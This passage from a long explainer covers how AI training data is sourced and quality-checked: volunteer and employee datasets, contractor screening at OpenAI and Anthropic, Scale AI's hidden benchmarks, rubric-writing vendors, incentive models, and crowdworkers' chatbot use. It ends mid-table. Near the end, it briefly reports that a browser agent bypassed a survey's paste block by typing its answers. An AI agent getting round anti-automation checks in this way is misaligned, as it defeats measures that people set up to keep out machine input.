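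The records in Dolly 15k also have no quality ratings, so a developer has to trust them all equally or find another way to judge them. OpenAssistant's data includes reviewers' scores, which a developer can use to discard poor replies.

The dataset lacks rankings partly because Databricks set out to copy only the first stage of OpenAI's method. Conover told Latent Space that he was not yet an expert in reinforcement learning from human preferences. He understood that it was hard to set up and needed a fair number of labels, and he was "just trying to ship".

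The change made halfway through could have supplied some rankings with little extra work, because once two employees had answered versions of the same question, a third could have said which answer was better. But the published records don't link a rephrased question to the original, so a developer who wanted to collect those judgements later would first have to work out which questions belonged together. For the next Dolly, Conover looked instead to OpenAssistant's data, which he said he was eager to use.

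## How do commercial laboratories buy data from contractors?

Databricks was reluctant to have busy employees check every answer, but a laboratory that hires contractors can pay for as much checking as it wants. It can also reject applicants who do badly on a test and stop giving work to anyone who gets careless. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) is the best-documented early example of this approach.

### How OpenAI chose and guided its contractors

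Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates in four ways before settling on their team of about 40:

- Candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as violent or political material. The researchers had flagged the same text and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
- Candidates ranked several model responses to customers' prompts, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
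- Candidates answered prompts on sensitive subjects, and the researchers graded the answers from 1 to 7.
- Candidates said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to help assemble a varied team.

The rough pass marks were 75% agreement with OpenAI's staff and an average grade of 6, though the researchers made the final choice subjectively. Candidates could fail because they were careless or because they disagreed with the staff after careful thought, so the screening favoured people who already shared the researchers' judgement. OpenAI also hired a separate group from the same vendors without screening them. They agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened contractors did, so the screening may not have made the team more consistent.

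The researchers revised the instructions during the project, partly because some were confusing. While producing training data, the contractors put helpfulness to the user above truth and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations of InstructGPT, the researchers told them to put truth and harmlessness first. If a prompt asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for example, a truthful response had to reject the premise, and a reply that the reasons were unclear counted as misleading.

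In the evaluations, the contractors also answered the same yes-or-no questions about every response, such as whether it invented facts or gave harmful advice. The rubrics that laboratories buy now can be much more specific, listing what a good answer to a single prompt must contain.

OpenAI had 12,725 demonstrations for training and rankings for 33,207 prompts. Each ranking covered four to nine responses, which yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs in total. Customers wrote four fifths of the prompts used for ranking. Few of them were giving GPT-3 plain instructions when the project began, so contractors wrote 89% of the demonstration prompts.

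The count of demonstrations is a little misleading because contractors often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers built multiple demonstrations from it by sampling different sets of those examples. The 13,000 that Databricks set out to match therefore counts some writing more than once. The responses were also short: where a contractor had written the prompt, half had 18 tokens or fewer, about 14 words. For both reasons, Dolly 15k may well contain more original writing.

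### Anthropic's small crowd

Anthropic selected people quite differently, and published its method a month later in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge a model's responses well. They spot-checked contributors' writing, which was easy, and never filtered anyone for agreeing or disagreeing with them.

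The researchers recruited mainly on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and limited the work to experienced people in the United States. They had the impression that data from elsewhere was worse but did not study this systematically. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data, so the researchers assessed only those people, kept a list of the good ones and invited them to a channel on Slack, the workplace chat service. They also hired people through Upwork.

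Contributors chatted with a model about anything they liked. At each turn they saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The researchers mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
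|---|---|---|
| An early model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The early model, with a preference model picking the best of several responses (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained on the comparisons so far, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

For the third batch, the researchers needed contributors who would keep coming back to judge each new model. OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked one another's replies, so the organisers could not learn directly from those rankings what mistakes their latest model made.

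Bai and colleagues hoped that diversity and "the 'wisdom of the crowd'" would make up for light checking. But the crowd was small, and if the 80% share held throughout, those 20 people made about 6,500 comparisons each. The researchers later checked about 320 comparisons and agreed with the contributors on only 63%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They suspected that the sample was unusually poor.

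### How do vendors check thousands of people?

Both laboratories could talk to their main contributors in a chat channel. A vendor with thousands of contractors has to rely more on procedures, and there are five common ones:

1. A qualification test determines who may start.
2. The vendor hides tasks with known answers among the ordinary ones and tracks each person's score.
3. Several people do the same task separately, and the vendor compares their answers. If they disagree, someone may have been careless or the task may be ambiguous.
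4. More trusted contributors review what others have produced and correct it or send it back.
5. The vendor stops giving work to people who do badly.

Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019) describes a system built for OpenAI when it was fine-tuning GPT-2. Contractors read a snippet of text and picked the continuation that was, for example, the most descriptive or the most positive in sentiment. OpenAI was training the model on their choices as they came in, so it wanted each one within 30 minutes, at a rate of about 5,000 an hour.

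Scale normally sent each task to several people and held back finished batches until it was confident in them. OpenAI's deadline left no time for either, so Scale gave each task to one person and sent the answer straight to OpenAI. Because it could no longer check answers before delivery, Scale checked the people doing the tasks.

Scale needed hidden test tasks, which it called benchmarks. Its staff had usually written these by hand, but OpenAI kept starting new experiments, and the questions were so subjective that good test tasks were hard to find. Scale automated the process with software that gave a small sample of each new project to several of the most trusted contractors. If nearly all of them chose the same answer to a task, it became a benchmark. The wider workforce could start only when there were enough benchmarks.

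A few hidden tasks can distinguish careful workers from those who guess. In a hypothetical example, a vendor hides ten tasks with four options each and removes anyone who gets fewer than seven right. A person guessing at random has about a 0.4% chance of passing, while a careful person who gets 90% of such tasks right has about a 99% chance.

The method fails if contractors can easily guess the answer, and Scale's contractors found a way to do so. In the project on descriptive writing, the most descriptive continuation was usually the longest. Contractors who picked the longest option every time kept their scores within Scale's limits and earned far more than they would have by reading the text. In the invented example, if the longest option is correct in 85% of the hidden tasks, someone who always chooses it without reading passes 95% of the time.

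Scale noticed the problem when an audit found a drop in quality and the average time per task began to fall. It added benchmarks in which the longest option was wrong. If the longest option is right only half the time, the contractor in the example, who always picks it, passes 17% of the time. With 20 hidden tasks and a pass mark of 14, that falls to 6%. Scale also learned to show more benchmarks to contractors whose work seemed to be getting worse, because showing everyone benchmarks at a fixed rate took too long to confirm a problem.

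Scale's staff audited contractors whose scores were close to the cut-off, in case the software was removing good ones or keeping bad ones. OpenAI's researchers had labelled a small sample, which Scale had contractors relabel every day, and an alert went off if the quality fell too low.

Scale AI acknowledged that its benchmark tasks left out difficult cases, because a task became a benchmark only if trusted contractors nearly all agreed on it. For example, a choice between useful advice about flat dough and a remark about the history of yeast would make a good benchmark, but a choice between two decent pieces of advice would not, even though a developer may learn more from the second if it is made carefully. The benchmarks could therefore be used to detect contractors who weren't paying attention, but they were of little use for assessing how well contractors judged close calls.

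Hidden tasks also suit short work with definite answers. Many tasks now take hours and produce an original piece of writing with no single correct answer, so vendors have to rely more on reviewers. For *You Could Be Next*, a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 people who had done this kind of work. At the vendor Mercor, other contractors reviewed finished tasks. Across the industry, some people's job was to grade rubrics that others had written. On Surge AI's platform, Data Annotation Tech, people often learned that the company had dropped them only when they logged in and found no tasks.

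### Why did laboratories start buying rubrics?

A ranking records which response a person liked, and people tend to like answers that sound authoritative. For example, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that contributors often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, even though the contributors had been told that "lying isn't helpful" and could easily have checked the links by clicking on them.

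Reward models trained on such choices can have the same weakness. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asked how American presidential elections work. One response admitted to not knowing and suggested a Google search. The other was a polished explanation that gave the total number of electors as 270, when the total is 538 and 270 is the number a candidate needs to win. Anthropic's reward model scored the polished answer much higher. The test was unusually hard because people had written both responses and the model had trained only on machine-written ones. Still, all three of the model's confident mistakes in that set of tests followed the same pattern.

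Better responses are also harder to tell apart. The reward model became less accurate when both responses had high scores, and Bai and colleagues thought this was partly because choosing between sophisticated answers may take more ability. People presumably have the same difficulty. For example, a contributor with no legal training can see that a contract clause is badly written but may not notice that it is unenforceable.

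According to Dzieza, people in the industry grew more worried around the beginning of 2025 that progress was slowing. Chatbots trained on human grading had become very good at sounding smart but were still too unreliable to be useful for much. Software was the exception, because a computer can run code and check whether it works, which lets a model improve by trial and error. A financial analysis or an advertisement can't be tested this way, so laboratories started paying professionals to write rubrics as the nearest equivalent.

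Take the prompt about bread dough that hasn't risen after two hours. A baker might write this rubric, and it would give the following marks to Response A, which suggested a warmer spot, another hour's wait and then new yeast:

| Criterion | Points available | Response A |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests moving the dough somewhere warmer | 3 | 3 |
| Says how long to wait before checking again | 2 | 2 |
| Suggests fresh yeast if the dough still doesn't rise | 2 | 2 |
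| Explains how to test the fresh yeast before adding it | 3 | 0 |

A simple way to turn this into a reward for training is to divide the points earned by the points available:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here wᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, and cᵢ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Response A scores 7/10, or 0.7. The response about the history of yeast scores 0, and the demonstration that explained how to foam the yeast in lukewarm water scores 1. The rubric records what A left out, whereas a ranking would record only that A was better than the response about history.

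A language model can apply the rubric, so the laboratory can use one rubric to score thousands of new responses without going back to the expert who wrote it. That makes it easier to justify paying an expert for several hours' work on a single prompt.

Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards* tested training with rubric scores on HealthBench-1k, a set of medical questions. A model trained this way scored 0.3194, against 0.2489 for one trained with a single overall rating per response, an improvement of 28%. Scale sells this kind of data, so it had an interest in the result. The experiment compared two ways of scoring responses, so it doesn't show how much the improvement depends on having a human expert write the rubric.

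A rubric can cover only what its author thought of. A response could meet all four of the baker's criteria, also advise leaving the dough in a hot oven overnight, and still get full marks. The author can add penalties for mistakes like this only after anticipating or seeing them, which is one reason to have someone else review the rubric.

Laboratories still buy judgements of ordinary chat replies. Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, a company profile, describes contributors who compared responses and explained their choices, as well as experts who wrote rubrics. In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, the sociologist Casilli (2025) quotes a newspaper report that thousands of people were checking the responses of Google's Gemini in subjects from medicine to astrophysics.

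### The expert-contractor industry

OpenAI and Anthropic described their early procedures in research papers, including some unflattering details. Public accounts of the work in 2025 and 2026 come largely from vendors and from contractors who have signed confidentiality agreements. The vendors' figures are best read as advertising to customers and recruits. The contractors can describe what they did but often have to guess what it was for.

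Mercor shows how quickly the business has grown. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies through AI-conducted interviews. So many AI developers asked for professionals to produce training data that the company switched to supplying them. Investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in November 2026 that the company had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation.

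Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes Mercor, Surge and similar platforms as middlemen that supply programmers, legal experts, investment bankers and journalists to companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, began directing its users to this work in 2025. Dzieza found vendors seeking medical experts, chefs, police sergeants and, in one advertisement, specialists in the humour of North American teenagers.

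Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, and Scale AI says it has more than 700,000 people with degrees. These figures aren't comparable, since Mercor is counting people at work and Scale is probably counting everyone registered with it. Surge promotes its Supreme Court litigators and platinum-selling musicians, but these examples are weak evidence of who does a typical task.

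Only about half a dozen AI companies buy this data in bulk, often through contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Mercor claims in a recruiting notice, Wellfound's *Mercor careers*, that all of the top five AI laboratories use it. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that OpenAI and Anthropic have been clients, and that Meta was one until a security breach led it to leave.

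Mercor has been looking for customers beyond the leading laboratories. Foody says large technology firms, developers of open models and Fortune 500 companies now use the services it built for those laboratories. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company also plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and wants Chinese model developers as clients.

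### Getting hired

Applicants to a Mercor listing for general researchers, *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, follow the usual steps of sending a résumé, talking to an AI interviewer for three minutes and completing a short paid assessment. OpenAI's researchers had earlier compared each candidate's judgements with their own. An automated interview lets a vendor screen far more people at little extra cost, but a few minutes of conversation is weak evidence that someone can write a good rubric.

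Mercor also offers training through its *Rubric Academy Fellowship*, a paid course of three to five hours on pairing prompts with rubrics. Mercor stresses in its advertisement that the course gives background knowledge and doesn't tell contractors how to do their work. That wording may have a legal purpose, since contractors have sued Mercor, arguing that it controls their work so closely that they are really employees.

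In its standing advertisement *Generalist Expert*, Mercor promises recruits that their standards will "become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against". Some jobs involve less discretion. In *JSON-fluent & Rubrics Expert*, posted on 24 July, Mercor sought graders for a weekend sprint starting that day, to mark model outputs against an existing rubric.

The people whom Dzieza interviewed gave a less orderly picture of the work than the listings do:

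| | Mercor's listings | Contractors' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Short AI interview and a paid assessment | One person applied for dozens of jobs and got three |
| Guidance | "Clearly structured responsibilities" | Contradictory instructions from inexperienced managers |
| Hours | Part-time, on the contractor's own schedule | Half an hour's notice of new tasks, then a rush to claim them |
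| Duration | Projects may end early | One project stopped two days after a contractor joined |
| Customer | "A leading AI lab" | "The client" |

Most of these people used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Although there were more than 30 interviews, they can't establish how common each problem is. But the accounts agree with the listings that projects can end suddenly and that contractors don't know whom they are working for.

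### What happens during a project?

Dzieza interviewed Katya, a former journalist and content marketer. After talking to Mercor's AI interviewer, she signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. She then joined a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already working. For each task, a contractor wrote a prompt that a user might give a chatbot, then the ideal response, then a detailed checklist of what made that response ideal. Each task took several hours.

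Laboratories can use the ideal response as a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, they can have the model attempt the prompt and score its attempts against the rubric. Some contractors also write out the steps they took to reach the answer, phrased as if a chatbot were thinking to itself, so that a model can learn to work through similar problems.

Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing rubrics to designing a bar exam. Laboratories often want tasks that their model will fail, because if every attempt gets full marks, reinforcement learning has no better response to favour and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Vendors therefore ask for "stumpers", prompts that the current model can't handle. One contractor spent her time looking for inventory dashboards that a model would build badly.

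Other projects imitate a whole workplace. In what Mercor calls world-building, a team of consultants, bankers or lawyers gets its own email accounts, calendars and chat, and produces a hundred or more documents for an invented business problem, such as whether a mining company should enter the data-centre business. Another team then gives a model tasks that use those documents, finds some that it fails, and writes the ideal answers and rubrics for those tasks.

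These projects suit models that do office work as well as answer questions. Palazzolo reports in *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI ‘Co-Workers’* that laboratories were teaching models to use business software such as Salesforce and Zendesk. The laboratories also train models in copies of such programs, where mistakes don't affect real customers.

Vendors forbid contractors to use AI for this work because customers are paying for human expertise. Mercor's monitoring program, Insightful, records activity on the contractor's computer and tracks working time to the second. Companies say they need such software to count hours accurately and catch people using chatbots. The software doesn't measure the quality of a rubric, so someone still has to read it.

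Secrecy probably makes the work harder to do well. Mercor's managers gave projects codenames and didn't identify the customer, and contractors who found out couldn't tell even their colleagues. They had no way to ask the laboratory what it wanted. When a television producer asked for guidance on Slack, the reply was a joke picture with the words "Use your judgment". In 2022, by contrast, OpenAI's small team could ask the researchers questions.

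People throughout the industry described the same buying cycle to Dzieza. A laboratory finds that its model is weak at chemistry, for example, and orders data from a vendor, which recruits chemists. They produce a batch, then wait while the laboratory tests how the data affects the model. The laboratory may come back with a slightly different request, perhaps for organic chemistry only, and the other chemists lose their places. If the new tasks take longer than the vendor allowed for in its price, the vendor cuts pay or shortens the time limits. The laboratory may also decide that it has enough data, or go to another vendor.

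As models improve, experts in a subject can run out of useful things to write. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* that experts in some fields were finding it much harder to stump the models. A linguist told Dzieza that he had usually written three or four rubrics a week for a year, but by late 2025 the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. He and his colleagues were then lucky to finish one rubric a week each. The project ended, and the new listings he saw were for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.

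## What do points, prizes and hourly pay lead people to do?

OpenAssistant gave its volunteers points, Databricks offered its employees a prize, and vendors pay contractors by the hour or by the task. Under each scheme, people could earn more without producing better data.

| Scheme | What earns the reward | Cheapest way to earn more |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant's points | Completed tasks, with extra points for replies that other volunteers rate highly | Choose quick tasks and write what reviewers tend to like |
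| Databricks' contest | Being one of the 20 most productive employees that week | Write short records in easy categories |
| Hourly pay | Time on the clock | Work slowly |
| Pay per task | Each task the vendor accepts | Hurry |

### Easy tasks, haste and long hours

Databricks employees who wanted the prize had good reason to avoid summaries, which took far more thought than listing the names in a passage. Most employees probably weren't trying to win, because there were only 20 winners among thousands of people, and someone who had written three records by midweek had little chance of catching up.

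OpenAssistant's extra points for assistant replies evidently didn't make up for the extra work, given the surplus of unanswered prompts.

Hourly pay rewards contractors for stretching out their work, which is presumably one reason Mercor's software tracks working time to the second. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Scale AI's platform Outlier and its competitors, reports that some platforms cut pay for overtime. Contractors on those platforms have a reason to hurry instead.

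Sometimes the customer or vendor sets the pace. Fortune (2023) described documents that gave Google's contractors as little as three minutes to check an answer from its Bard chatbot. Three weeks earlier, Fortune (2023) had reported that Ed Stackhouse, who had worked for the vendor Appen, complained of getting two minutes for something that would take 15. Two minutes is too little time for even a motivated worker to check a medication dose properly.

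Insecure work can also lead people to keep working when they are tired. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese feature about contractors, reports that after Katya's first Mercor project vanished, she accepted a new job on a Sunday evening, had an introductory call 45 minutes later, and graded chatbot conversations until she had to sleep. This was sensible because she needed the money and couldn't count on having work the next day, but her last few gradings were probably not her best.

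### When does careful work pay?

A simple model helps to explain when people will take trouble over their work. Let p be the reward for an accepted task, q the chance that careless work passes review, and e the extra effort that careful work takes, valued in the same units as p. If careful work always passes, a careful contributor gains p − e and a careless one gains pq on average. Careful work therefore pays when:

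p(1 − q) > e

Suppose a task needs approval from two of three reviewers, and each independently catches careless work 70% of the time. Careless work passes if exactly two reviewers miss the problem (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189) or if all three do (0.3³ = 0.027), so q = 0.216. If the task pays $10 and careful work always passes, care adds $7.84 to the expected reward. This is just enough to make care worthwhile for a contributor who would want $7 for the extra effort.

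But reviewers often share blind spots. A confident but false statement about tax law may fool all three because none of them knows tax law. If a fifth of careless answers contain a flaw that no reviewer can see, and the reviewers catch the rest at the same rate as before, q rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.216, or 0.373. Care now adds only $6.27, less than it costs.

Adding reviewers does little about the blind spot. With five independent reviewers and three approvals needed, q falls to 0.163 if there is no blind spot, but it is still 0.330 if there is one, and no number of reviewers can bring it below 0.2. A contributor who discovers the blind spot can also exploit it, as Scale AI's contractors did when they noticed that the longest option was usually the right one.

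Reviewers can also reject good work. If each of the original three wrongly rejects a fifth of careful answers, about 90% of careful answers pass. The gain from care then drops from $7.84 to $6.80, even without a blind spot. Vendors make this kind of mistake. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets that labelled some contractors "cheating" and other documents that named people who had been "mistakenly banned".

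The model has different implications for each scheme. OpenAssistant gave volunteers some points as soon as they submitted something, so only the later points, which depended on peer review, could encourage care. At Databricks, almost nobody checked the records, so q was close to 1. A bigger prize would have brought in more records but given people no more reason to write good ones.

For a contractor, p includes the future work that a ban would take away, so a vendor can deter carelessness with the prospect of a long project. This threat is weaker if the project may end in two days anyway, and it works only if the vendor catches careless workers. According to Futurism's summary of an Inc. magazine investigation, weak vetting at Scale AI let "spammers" collect money for bogus work on its Google projects.

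### What did the volunteers get out of it?

Some volunteers liked the work, so their effort was rational under the model even though points bought nothing. For a volunteer who enjoys spending an evening looking up why nobody can divide by zero, e is zero or negative, and they will do the work properly with no reward.

OpenAssistant's survey of 270 volunteers gives some support to this. Kilcher and colleagues report that respondents gave varied reasons for contributing and that about 41% had never contributed to a community project before, so the project had reached well beyond the usual open-source crowd.

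| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm glad I contributed | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| It was clear how to contribute | 81% | 11% | 8% |
| The tasks were enjoyable and engaging | 62% | 28% | 10% |
| The messages I rated or ranked were of really high quality | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| I could always ask for help | 59% | 32% | 10% |
| The tasks were repetitive | 41% | 37% | 21% |

At least ten people must have found the tasks both enjoyable and repetitive, because the two groups add up to more than the whole sample. Although 96% were glad, 62% enjoyed the tasks, which suggests that many people valued having helped more than doing the tasks.

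But the sample was recruited on Discord and is biased in the project's favor. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that active contributors were more likely to answer, and only about 2% of the volunteers responded.

The survey also can't separate the effect of the points from the effect of enjoyment. That would have required giving points to only some of the volunteers.

### Do leaderboards and higher pay improve quality?

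Experiments have tested the effects of pay and points on other tasks. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts varied what people on Mechanical Turk earned for putting traffic photographs in order. Higher pay led people to sort more sets of photographs, but no more accurately. Elisa Mekler and colleagues found in 2017 that adding points, levels and leaderboards to an image-tagging task led people to write more tags, but not better ones.

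Paying directly for quality can work. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues found that bonuses for good work helped on some tasks, such as proofreading, but not on others. They attributed the difference to whether extra effort can improve the result. Rereading a page will turn up more typos, but spending longer on a diagnosis won't help someone with no medical training judge it better.

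Writing an assistant reply seems closer to proofreading, since an hour of research usually makes the answer better. Choosing between two good replies may be closer to the diagnosis. None of these experiments involved training data for chatbots, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### The same shortcut for everyone

Chatbots have made carelessness much harder to spot. An answer pasted from one takes seconds and usually reads well, so reviewers are likely to approve it. If they approve it 90% of the time, writing the answer by hand adds only $1 to the expected reward in the $10 example.

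People have submitted chatbot text as their own under all three sourcing models, and all three have relied on bans. OpenAssistant also deleted the contributions of the people it banned, and its filters searched for "knowledge cutoff after September 2021" and for chatbots' descriptions of themselves. Filters like these catch only people who paste text without reading it. In a later study of online surveys, one participant pasted text that included "Ask ChatGPT", from a button in the chatbot's interface, and deleted those words before submitting.

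An employee caught breaking Databricks' rule against chatbot text would have had to explain it to the company, which is probably a stronger deterrent than a ban from a volunteer website. But the contest rewarded volume, which made it tempting to paste in chatbot text. Because the records are anonymous, outsiders can't check whether one prolific employee wrote suspiciously like ChatGPT.

Contractors have more at stake. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several of OpenAI's thousands of contractors had lost their work for using AI to do it. The rules for these projects ban ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and even AI detectors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). Banning Grammarly makes some sense if the customer wants to know how people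 write without help, though many people would regard Grammarly as a spellchecker.

### How many paid workers use chatbots?

Most measurements of how often paid workers use language models come from crowdsourcing platforms, where people do short tasks for many customers. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West published the first estimate in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They had people on Mechanical Turk summarize research abstracts, then used keystroke data and a text classifier to estimate that 33–46% had used a language model.

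A month or so later, on the research platform Prolific, the figure was about a third. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, then assigned 720 people to different versions of the same task to see what would reduce it. Their classifier gave these estimates:

| Instruction | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
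|---|---|---|---|
| None about chatbots | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use them | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with an obstacle cut use of language models by more than 40%, while politely asking people to use their own words had almost no effect by itself. The researchers identified 31 people who had used a model by near-certain signs, such as pasted fragments of ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them admitted using one when asked afterwards.

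The latest measurements, from July and August 2025, differ widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and flagged people who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using a chatbot. They flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, even with only about 50 people in each group, though the researchers had no way to confirm who had used a chatbot. Everyone in both groups had an approval rate above 98% for earlier work. If so many of the people on Mechanical Turk were cutting corners, customers there must have been approving almost anything, which in the model means q was close to 1.

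When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, they suspected at least 27.5% of people of using a chatbot. This was well below the earlier figure, although they had to detect it differently. But 29.4% now gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Apparently, many people who wanted the money for little effort gave useless answers instead of using a chatbot.

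Browser agents, which fill in web pages by themselves, may make these checks obsolete. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin found that Anthropic's agent got past the block on pasting because it typed its answers without triggering paste events. It refused all 30 times when the survey asked for human answers only, whereas Perplexity's agent finished 7 of 30 such surveys. Newer agents may behave differently.

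Many researchers are unsure how to recognise answers written by a language model. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, nine of whom admitted using AI to fill in parts of the questionnaire. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed some written by a language model, and 28 of those 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using a language model took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though that difference could have been chance.

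These figures concern surveys and summaries, so they can't be applied directly to a vendor whose contractors pass a background check and work under monitoring software. Expert work also pays more, so people have more to lose if the vendor catches them using a chatbot, but also a stronger reason to use one if they think the vendor won't notice.

### Is chatbot help always bad?

The summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues classed as machine-written kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others. The machine-written summaries were also much more similar to one another. Directly asking people not to use chatbots made the human-written summaries slightly worse, but the experiment did not show why.

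A total ban on using language models may reduce accuracy on some tasks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large preference dataset built using both people and language models. In that project, people who could use language models to check facts and supply expertise scored 87% and 77% on two measures, compared with 81% and 76% for people working alone. The advantage was largest on objective tasks, where a model with tools can verify the answer.

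That result is about judging responses, and the developers chose how people used the tools. When a contractor secretly pastes in a demonstration written by another model, the laboratory pays the human rate for that model's writing.

### Paying for judgements that nobody can check

Preference data pose a harder problem, because two careful people can disagree about which response is better. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed how a company might monitor and pay the people who supply these data. In their model, a contributor judges a share η of the tasks carefully and chooses at random between the two responses for the rest. The company wants to know η but sees only the contributor's choices.

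A company can check contributors' work by having an expert repeat some of their tasks. On three of the four preference datasets studied, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 tasks per contributor to distinguish good contributors from mediocre ones with reasonable confidence. A company that can pay an expert to repeat that many tasks for each contributor might as well have the expert do the work instead.

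Liu and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks twice and checking whether their answers match. The chance of a match is ½ + η(1 − δ)/2, where η is the chance that a person answers carefully and δ is the chance that a careful person is unsure enough to guess the second time.

Suppose that on a set of close calls, a careful contributor and the expert each prefer the same response 75% of the time, and that δ is 0.1. The two checks then give these agreement rates:

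| Agreement with | Always careful | Careful on 80% of tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert | 62.5% | 60% | 2.5 points |
| Their own earlier answer | 95% | 86% | 9 points |

With 100 checked tasks, chance typically shifts agreement with the expert by about five percentage points, enough to hide the difference. The repeated tasks reveal the difference much more reliably, without an expert.

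Repeated tasks measure consistency, so they can miss careless people who don't answer at random. Someone who always picks the longer response will match their own earlier answers perfectly, and so will someone who remembers those answers. Scale AI's experience suggests that contractors can find very consistent shortcuts.

The paper then compares two ways of paying for the measured quality. A bonus scheme pays a fixed extra amount to anyone above a threshold, while a linear scheme pays a little more for each additional match. As the number of checked tasks, n, grows, both approach the result the company would get if it could see η directly. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n under linear pay but more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n), under a bonus. Going from 100 checked tasks to 400 cuts the shortfall to a quarter under linear pay and to a little under half under a bonus.

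A bonus does worse because it gives people a reason to clear the threshold safely but little reason to improve after that. Earlier theoretical work had favoured bonuses, but it assumed that people choose from a few fixed levels of effort. Liu and colleagues let effort vary continuously, which seems more realistic for someone labelling a thousand pairs a week. Their result is mathematical and assumes that people understand their contract and respond to it rationally. Liu and colleagues didn't test the schemes on paid contributors.

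*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) studies ordinary chatbot users, who aren't paid but sometimes see two responses and click on the better one. These users know what they wanted, but they have no reason to read both responses, and a company can't insert test questions because users write their own prompts.

To identify inattentive users, Cai and Li take the two responses from different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's response a share μ of the time, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability ½ + η(μ − ½). With μ at 0.7, attentive users choose the stronger model's response 70% of the time, compared with 50% for people who click at random. An algorithm estimates each user's η from their history, and the company discards the choices of inattentive users. Cai and Li report that training on the filtered data improved the models.

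The company needs a separate estimate of μ, because a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 0.6, or attentive only a fifth of the time if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples to estimate it.

A user with unusual but sincere tastes may also look inattentive, so filtering could remove the minority opinions a developer most needs to hear. If the stronger model writes longer answers, someone who picks the longer one without reading either will seem to judge very well.

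## What does each source cost, and who bears the cost?

Careful work takes time, whether a laboratory pays for it, an employer diverts it from other work or a volunteer gives it away.

### The cost of one accepted example

For paid work, the cost of one accepted example is roughly:

c = w(t + r·s)(1 + m)/a

Here w is hourly pay, t is the number of hours needed to write the example, r is the number of reviews, s is the time per review, and m is the vendor's margin and other overheads as a share of pay. The share of examples the laboratory accepts is a, and dividing by it spreads the cost of rejected work over the accepted examples.

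Suppose everyone earns the same hourly rate, writing an example takes half an hour, two people review it for six minutes each, the vendor adds 50%, and the laboratory accepts 80% of the examples.

| Step | At $20 an hour | At $400 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for 0.7 hours of writing and reviewing | $14 | $280 |
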